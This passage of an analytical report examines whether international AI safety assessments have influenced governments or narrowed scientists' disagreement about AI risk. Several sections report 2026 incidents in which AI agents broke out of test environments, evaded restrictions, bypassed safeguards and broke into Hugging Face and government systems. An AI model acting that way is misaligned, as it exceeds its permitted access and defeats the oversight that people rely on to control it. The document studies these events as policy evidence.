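Later that month, experts discussed the summer's meetings at a forum organised by Brookings, an American think tank. Some thought the UN panel's report had helped extend the UN's discussion from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the Geneva talks too abstract and saw no clear way forward. Participants also thought that international meetings were converging on a common list of risks, partly because of the Safety Report and the UN panel's report. If they are right, the reports have had a real effect, but only on agendas. The forum keeps speakers anonymous, so readers can't check whether any of them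 helped write the reports they credited.

### Bridgetown, November 2026

The most recent meeting was a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November. Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He said governments were too often "playing catch-up", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

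He also said that countries needed a shared understanding of emerging risks. Two series of reports were already supposed to provide one, and he had announced in July that the science was here. He may have meant that governments had received the science but not absorbed it, which would fairly describe the previous two years.

The summit's formal result, the Bridgetown Call to Action, asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI processors. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep the most advanced AI under human control, so loss of control is back on the diplomatic agenda after being absent in Paris. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the framework.

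### What each government took from the Safety Report

**Britain.** Kyle's letter of January 2025 introduced the report to Parliament as a "scientific evidence base for policymakers". From its contents he drew only the obvious point that people will benefit from AI safely only if someone manages the risks. He praised progress towards "an international consensus" and did not mention the disagreements among the report's 96 contributors.

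The most ambitious British document since then is *Guardrails for growth*, which Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published on 18 November 2026. *Guardrails for growth* identifies ten gaps in Britain's rules, such as having no legal power to inspect AI models and no duty to report serious incidents. The summary justifies the proposals with recent events in which AI agents "have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards", and does not mention the Safety Report. The first chapter's discussion of the dangers begins with the committee's own witnesses and a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service.

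**Australia.** The government's web page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to using the report's contents. Officials summarise its findings that AI keeps improving and is causing more harm, explain that progress could slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, and conclude that this uncertainty makes good risk management more important. But they don't connect any of this to an Australian law or programme, and they present the uncertainty as a fact about the future without saying that experts disagree about it.

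**The European Union.** The Safety Report can't have influenced the AI Act much, because the European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, two months before the report's interim edition came out. The code of practice on how developers can comply with the Act came later, in July 2025. But Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, so even a close match between it and the report might show only that he had worked on both. No public account traces a rule in the code to a finding in the report. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months, but this is little evidence of the report's influence either way, since those obligations mostly concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and not the most advanced models.

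**India.** At the New Delhi summit, the government's principal scientific adviser, Ajay Sood, described a "techno-legal" approach that builds rules into the design of AI systems. It draws on India's experience with digital public services, such as its identity and payment systems. India names a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, but there is no documented link between the Safety Report and India's national framework.

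China also names a panel member, and China Daily reported on the 2026 edition, noting that it makes no specific policy recommendations. Chinese institutions are also producing their own assessments. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published one in November 2026 (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*). Most of the assessment's contributors are Chinese, though one of its three leaders works at Cambridge. It does not represent any government's position.

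Qiao and colleagues consider criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems the most pressing risks. They write that catastrophic risks, including loss of control, "remain insufficiently understood" and that developers should test for dangerous capabilities before releasing a model. This is close to the Safety Report's position, but neither the executive summary nor the description of sources mentions it. Of the 24 countries whose preparedness they assessed, fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked for more openness about such incidents and near misses.

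The United States has continued to act on advanced AI without any known reference to the Safety Report. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order gives no purpose for this access beyond deciding which models it covers. The government's AI standards centre has separate agreements to test models from five companies. In September, several AI executives brought together by President Trump signed an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

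| Government or country | Document or policy | What it takes from the Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Kyle's letter, January 2025 | The name and one general point |
| Britain | Summary of the Commons committee's report, November 2026 | Nothing |
| Australia | Government web page, updated June 2026 | Several findings and the range of possible futures |
| European Union | Code of practice, July 2025 | No documented finding |
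| India | National governance framework | No documented use |
| China | World Internet Conference summary, November 2026 | Nothing |
| United States | Executive order, June 2026 | No documented use |

None of these documents is known to cite the disagreement among AI scientists, although describing it was one of the report's main tasks. Officials have little reason to mention it. A minister proposing a law does not want to advertise that experts are divided on the danger, and one opposing the law can simply say that the evidence is weak.

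### Citation and influence

A citation shows only that somebody knew the report existed. Showing influence would take other evidence, such as a draft law that officials changed after reading a chapter, or a minister who credited a finding for a decision. There are no known examples of either for the Safety Report or the UN panel.

The Safety Report is unlikely to leave clear traces in policy because it isn't allowed to recommend policies, so governments have no advice to visibly follow or reject. If Britain makes companies report serious AI incidents, for example, the idea could have come from the Safety Report, the Commons committee's witnesses, aviation or the news.

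Some influence would also be invisible. Officials on the panel read drafts and can brief their ministers, and a good briefing sometimes prevents a bad decision that nobody hears about. A lack of documented cases of influence is therefore weaker evidence against the report than it would be against a commission that had proposed 20 laws and seen none passed.

The clearest use of the report's treatment of uncertainty comes from outside government. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) cite the report for the gaps in the evidence and describe the same dilemma about whether to act early or wait. For example, tests may show that AI can help with some hacking tasks, but nobody can yet say how many more attacks an economy will suffer as a result. Their guide advises governments to focus less on estimating probabilities and more on resilience,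 which means reducing weak points, stopping harm from spreading and staying able to change course.

Resilience is a practical answer to expert disagreement, since a hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is better off whichever forecast proves right. But it doesn't help much with a disaster that nobody survives. The article appeared on an OECD blog on 4 December 2026 as its authors' own opinion, not as OECD policy. Mila, Bengio's institute, supported the guide, so the report's ideas are spreading partly among people already close to it.

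Events have probably influenced governments more than the reports have. The Commons committee and the OECD blog both begin their case with AI agents that escaped from test environments in 2026. The Safety Report had described laboratory versions of such behaviour months earlier, but members of Parliament cited the escapes. The earlier research may have helped them understand what had happened, though they don't say so in their summary.

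### Who will produce the next edition?

Britain has supported the Safety Report from the start. It commissioned Bengio, paid Mila for work on the report, and hosts the secretariat in its AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a number in the British technology department's research series and gives a British government contact address for questions. The total cost does not appear to be public.

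In early 2025, the UK government said it had agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". A year later the secretariat was still in London, and no new home has been announced since. Until there is one, the UK government alone can end the series by withdrawing its staff and money.

There also appears to be no public announcement of a third full edition or its chair. Planning for the 2026 edition began about a year before publication, so if an edition is due in early 2027, work on it should be well advanced. The series may still continue, and British officials wrote in 2025 that future reports would appear on its new website.

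The UN's arrangements are formally more secure, but only for a while. Its panel has a three-year term and is due to report again before the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that session, so it may no longer be meeting when the panel publishes later reports.

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. The Commons committee has asked for evidence on how the government could use the presidency to secure a global convention on AI safety. Negotiators would need an agreed account of the risks, so Britain has a reason to keep funding one.

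## Have the assessments narrowed the public split or made it official?

Writing an assessment together might bring rival scientists closer to agreement. It might also establish their disagreement as a fact that officials and journalists can cite. Both could happen at once on different questions, so each effect needs its own test.

| Outcome | What would count | What would not |
|---|---|---|
| The split narrows | A named scientist changes position, both sides accept a claim they used to dispute, or fewer questions remain in dispute | Both sides sign a text that avoids the question |
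| The split becomes official | A government, company or news outlet cites the recorded disagreement as a fact in its own right | Someone mentions the report, or quotes the scientists directly |

### Why agreement gives experts power

The political scientist Peter Haas explained how experts come to influence governments. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, described "epistemic communities". These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who have four things in common:

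- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes a problem, and so about which policies would help
- standards for judging what counts as knowledge
- a shared policy project.

A government facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know where its interests lie, and often looks for help only after a crisis. The experts then explain the causes and rule out some options. In time they take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their view becomes the normal one. If experts in several countries share that view, their governments tend to adopt similar policies. One of Haas's examples is protecting the ozone layer, where even atmospheric scientists employed by industry stuck to findings that hurt their company's immediate interests.

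None of this works well when experts are divided. Haas wrote that if the evidence is ambiguous and experts form rival factions, issues tend to be "resolved less on their technical merits than on their political ones". A minister who can find a respected scientist to support either policy can choose between them for reasons other than the evidence.

AI scientists as a whole do not meet Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Hinton and LeCun disagree about causes, and the 2023 adversarial collaboration found that sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments that the concerned side accepted. Sharing a profession isn't enough for Haas, who treats economists as a profession but says a school such as the Keynesians can be an epistemic community. By the same reasoning, the Chinese and Western scientists who signed the red lines on AI are closer to being one than AI researchers in general. Haas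 would expect such a group to gain influence through seats on advisory bodies, and Bengio has several. Under his theory, a divided field would have little influence, but one organised part of it could have a lot.

Experts may not need to be fully united to spread an idea. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler (1992) studied the American experts who helped spread the idea of nuclear arms control. They were several factions with enough common ground to stand together against their rivals. But they agreed that nuclear war was a serious danger, while AI scientists disagree about a point almost as basic.

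Haas also warned that a community's agreed knowledge is not necessarily true, so a narrower split would not always be an improvement. Agreement among experts does not always lead governments to cooperate, either. In talks on international commodity agreements, experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the talks collapsed. If AI scientists all came to agree with LeCun, governments would probably cooperate less than they do now.

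### The case for showing dissent

Moore and MacKenzie (2020) came close to the opposite conclusion in *Policymaking During Crises*, written during the COVID-19 pandemic, when British ministers kept saying that they were "following the science". They argued that leaders under pressure are tempted either to dismiss unwelcome advice as political or to hide behind advice that suits them. Hiding behind advice is harder when experts disagree in public and give their reasons, because ministers then have to defend their choice as a political one. Public disagreement also makes it easier to change course later, since the arguments against the old policy are already on record.

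They suggested that expert committees publish carefully written minority statements, or vote. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health have voted on whether particular substances cause cancer, and the votes showed that disciplines judge risk differently.

Dang (2023) argued in *Minority Reports* that when scientists can't agree, a majority report alone can hide conflicts in the evidence, so a minority report should go with it. Dang also considered the objections that this could divide the group, give fringe views a platform or let elites take over the process. The Safety Report's original rules guarded against fringe views by letting only government nominees add a note, which also prevented LeCun from adding one.

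Whether dissent helps or harms an assessment may depend on what its readers expect of science. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, quote the foreword to the IPCC's first report, which based the report's authority on a high degree of consensus but noted a minority of opinions it had not been able to accommodate. A single dissenter is enough to discredit such a report for readers who think good science ends in unanimity, while readers who expect scientists to differ see published dissent as a sign that the process was fair. A few open dissenters can even make a consensus more convincing, because complete unanimity may mean that people were afraid to object. But that argument requires a large majority on one side, and nobody has established that one exists on loss of control.

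Experiments support openness less than these arguments do. Gustafson and Rice (2020) examined 48 of them in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*. Telling people that scientists disagreed never had a positive effect, and it accounted for most of the negative results, such as lower credibility. Giving people error ranges or probabilities had positive effects or none.

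Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined the results of 43 articles and found a smaller negative effect of disagreement. It lowered people's attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations and did not affect credibility. This means that a person who has read about a disagreement would have a more favourable attitude than a person who hasn't about 47% of the time, compared with 50% if disagreement had no effect. Error ranges and probabilities also lowered attitudes slightly, which conflicts with the earlier review.

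So being open about disagreement probably does little harm to an assessment's standing with the public, but there is no good evidence that it earns extra trust. How the assessment presents the experts' views seems to matter too. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research on a supposed link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease. People trusted the source less when half the experts asserted the link and half denied it than when all the experts agreed that the matter was uncertain. But an assessment can't always truthfully say that the experts agree they are uncertain. Hinton admits that nobody can calculate the risk of extinction, but LeCun is quite sure that it is negligible, so a report that called them both uncertain would misrepresent LeCun.

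### Four scientists, 2023 to 2026

The most direct test of whether the assessments have narrowed the split is whether prominent scientists have changed their views. Of the four below, two have long worried about AI and two have long thought such worries misplaced.

| Scientist | Earlier position | September–October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed the May 2023 statement on extinction | The danger is perhaps ten years off or less | Expects it sooner |
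| Yoshua Bengio | Signed the same statement | The dangers are "real and imminent" | More urgent |
| Yann LeCun | Chance of catastrophe effectively zero (early 2025) | "Zero concerns" about extinction | None on extinction |
| Michael I. Jordan | Objected to the term "artificial intelligence" (2019) | Superintelligence is a "science-fiction term" | None |

Hinton says he has more than once concluded that the danger will arrive sooner than he had thought, and each revision took him further from LeCun. He could have learned from the Safety Report as one of its senior advisers, but he is not known to have credited it with any of these changes.

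The clearest change in Bengio's expectations appears in the Safety Report itself, in his January 2025 note on OpenAI's o3, a model that surprised him after his team had finished reviewing the evidence.

LeCun's view has hardly changed. Field (2025) used him as the example of an expert who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero. LeCun gave the same answer when Forlini asked him about the rogue agents in October 2026, and he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, "deluded", according to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026). In Seoul less than two weeks later, he said that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that developers can adjust language models not to give dangerous answers, 박 reported.

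LeCun also said there that robots will need an entirely new kind of AI that understands its surroundings and predicts what to do next. He chairs the company AMI Labs, so he probably has a commercial as well as a scientific reason to stress the limits of today's models.

Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning who now works at the French research institute Inria, told the newspaper Libération that the summer had been "totally frustrating". *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) reports that he pointed to two articles he wrote in 2019, which warned about the name "artificial intelligence" rather than any threat to humanity. He thinks the name was bound to produce hysteria. He attributed the talk of catastrophe to young employees of AI companies, many of them without an engineering background, who are surrounded by such conversations.

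Two of the four became more worried and two did not change their views, so the gap between them widened. The events of that summer made all four more certain of what they already thought. None is known to have credited an assessment with changing their mind.

These four may not be representative, because scientists who are famous for a position risk their reputations by abandoning it. Less prominent researchers may have moved further. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But a single survey result can't show whether views have changed, and any change would still need an explanation.

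### Did the disputed questions shrink?

Both sides now accept some claims that were once disputed. LeCun now concedes that AI does more than repeat existing knowledge in mathematics and software. After the break-in at Hugging Face, nobody in the public dispute denies that AI agents can do serious damage to a company's systems.

In both cases, the matter was settled by new results from models or by agents doing something nobody could explain away, rather than by an assessment. A new dispute then replaced the old one. People stopped arguing about whether agents could break out and began arguing about whether the agents' goals or the companies' negligence was to blame. The new question is more specific and investigators can look into it, which is a kind of progress, but the number of disputes hasn't fallen.

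The Safety Report did narrow one dispute on paper, by breaking the argument over the pace of progress into smaller questions. That helps readers see where scientists differ, but it does not mean the scientists agree. Neither Hinton nor LeCun has publicly adopted the report's version of the argument.

### Headlines about disagreement

Press coverage gives the best evidence that the split has become official, though there isn't much of it. The British trade publication Computer Weekly covered the interim edition in May 2024 under the headline "Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety". The document was meant to establish the state of the science, but the first thing readers learned about it was that the scientists disagreed. The article also mentions a less newsworthy point of broad agreement, that policymakers should prioritize understanding AI's effects better.

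Silicon Republic headlined its interview with Ireland's panel member about the January 2025 edition "The stakes are high", which emphasises danger rather than division. In February 2026, Computer Weekly gave its article on the new edition a neutral headline and opened with the report's finding that AI's overall path is "deeply uncertain". The article still described a disagreement about jobs, but on loss of control it said only that AI can't yet cause it and that there is too little evidence to tell when or how that might change. It left out the experts who consider loss of control implausible.

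This change fits the Safety Report's new emphasis, since the 2026 edition put more weight on convergence and on gaps in the evidence. The article also made a small error by listing the environment among the threats covered, although the edition has no section on it. The outlet had read two editions closely enough to notice the reduced coverage of bias but still missed part of the change in scope, so probably few general readers know what the report now leaves out.

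Three articles from two technology publications can't represent the world's press. But most coverage of the split in autumn 2026 didn't need an assessment, because reporters could interview the scientists directly. Fortune interviewed LeCun, Libération interviewed Jordan, and the BBC interviewed Hinton. Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not exist in five years. Marcus thought some of what Coxon said was true and some speculative, and complained that the media too rarely separate the two. An assessment could help reporters do that by showing which claims have evidence behind them.

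### Arguments for delay and for action

Haas described how politicians might misuse an uncertain forecast to justify a policy of "wait and watch", which postpones responsibility until someone else holds office. No government or company is known to have quoted the Safety Report's account of divided experts as a reason to wait, though it would suit that purpose well. Politicians who oppose new rules have had other arguments available, such as the economic opportunity that Vance stressed in Paris.

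In the known examples, people mostly responded to the report's uncertainty by calling for action. When the interim edition came out, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University told Computer Weekly that "while much remains unclear", public leaders needed to act against present harms such as bias and disinformation and prepare for more powerful AI. Australian officials later treated the uncertainty as a reason for better risk management, and the 2025 Singapore Consensus treated it as a reason for more research.

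Bommasani wrote in an academic paper that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, and cited the 2025 Safety Report as the source. This is the clearest case of someone citing the disagreement as a fact in its own right. The report is an official document, commissioned by governments, that describes experts as divided, so the split has become official in that limited sense.

But Bommasani helped write the Safety Report, Schaake contributed to it, and Bengio sat on the committee that drafted the Singapore Consensus. So far, the record of disagreement has circulated mainly among people who helped make it. The UN panel's September brief may bring that record to a wider audience, since it puts the dispute over extinction into a UN document that any diplomat can quote.

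### Too many causes at once

Even if opinion had clearly moved, it would be hard to say why. In 2026 the assessments appeared among events that attracted much more attention:

| 2026 | Assessments | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| February | Safety Report, second full edition | – |
| May–July | UN panel's preliminary report; second Singapore Consensus | OpenAI's agents evade restrictions and break into Hugging Face |
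| September | UN panel's brief on the agents | Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| October | – | OpenAI announces new results in mathematics |

The timing suggests that events mattered more than the assessments. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes growing alarm inside the industry and a resignation that drew attention to AI safety. CBS News (2026) reported that a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, after Coxon, a colleague, had resigned over similar concerns. Cerf wrote that alarm had become the dominant view within a few weeks. By then, the Safety Report had been available for seven months without any such effect.

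The assessments could still have influenced people more slowly. Someone who already knew the Safety Report's laboratory examples might have taken the break-in more seriously, but would probably mention only the break-in when explaining why they changed their mind.

Scientists are also likely to credit other sources because an assessment contains other people's research. A scientist who first learns of a persuasive experiment from the Safety Report will naturally cite the experiment. Counting the scientists who credit an assessment therefore underestimates its effect. Comparing its conclusions with scientists' views can overestimate the effect. When a stronger model appears, the report's writers and outside scientists both revise their views, so the next edition's conclusions and outside opinion can shift together even if nobody outside has read the report.

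The philosopher Steve Fuller, cited by De Pryck and Hulme, distinguishes an "essential" consensus, which comes from deliberation, from an "accidental" one, which forms when people reach the same view separately. If a thousand researchers had each independently become worried after watching the agents break out, the narrowing of opinion would have been accidental in Fuller's sense, and the assessments would not have caused it.

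### What a fair comparison would need

A convincing test would ask the same scientists the same questions before and after they read an assessment, and compare them with similar scientists who had read something else. Field has already used a small version of this design. Participants rated the survey's statements about AI, read a randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, one by the technologist Bill Joy about technology in general, and one by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, for comparison, was a Wired article that did not discuss existential risk.

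Researchers could use the Safety Report's pages on loss of control in place of the warnings. Because participants would be randomly assigned what to read, a new incident during the study would affect both groups alike, which would solve much of the attribution problem.

The study would have to be much larger than Field's, where about 28 people read each passage. If reading the pages changed attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations, the size of the effect Guo and colleagues found for disagreement, a simple comparison would need about 1,090 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. That is ambitious but possible, since AI Impacts' 2023 survey had more respondents than both groups combined.

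The researchers would also need to measure both the average answer and how far apart the answers were. If the report made everyone slightly more worried, the average would rise but the split would be as wide as before. The split would narrow only if people at the two ends moved towards each other.

An experiment on readers would not measure how taking part affects contributors. Contributors to the Safety Report spend months exchanging comments with people they disagree with, which may change their minds more than reading any finished text would. The secretariat could test this by asking each contributor for a few private estimates when work begins and again when it ends. Nobody has such evidence now, though the results would be only suggestive because there are about a hundred contributors and the chair selects most of them.

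Testing whether the split has become official would take a different kind of study. Researchers could take a fixed sample of newspapers, parliamentary debates and company statements and find each mention of disagreement among AI scientists. Boykoff and Boykoff did something similar with newspaper coverage of climate change. The researchers would then record whether the speaker cited an assessment and whether the speaker was arguing for waiting or for acting. The sample would have to begin well before the first edition came out in May 2024, because journalists were already writing about the quarrel between Hinton and LeCun by then.
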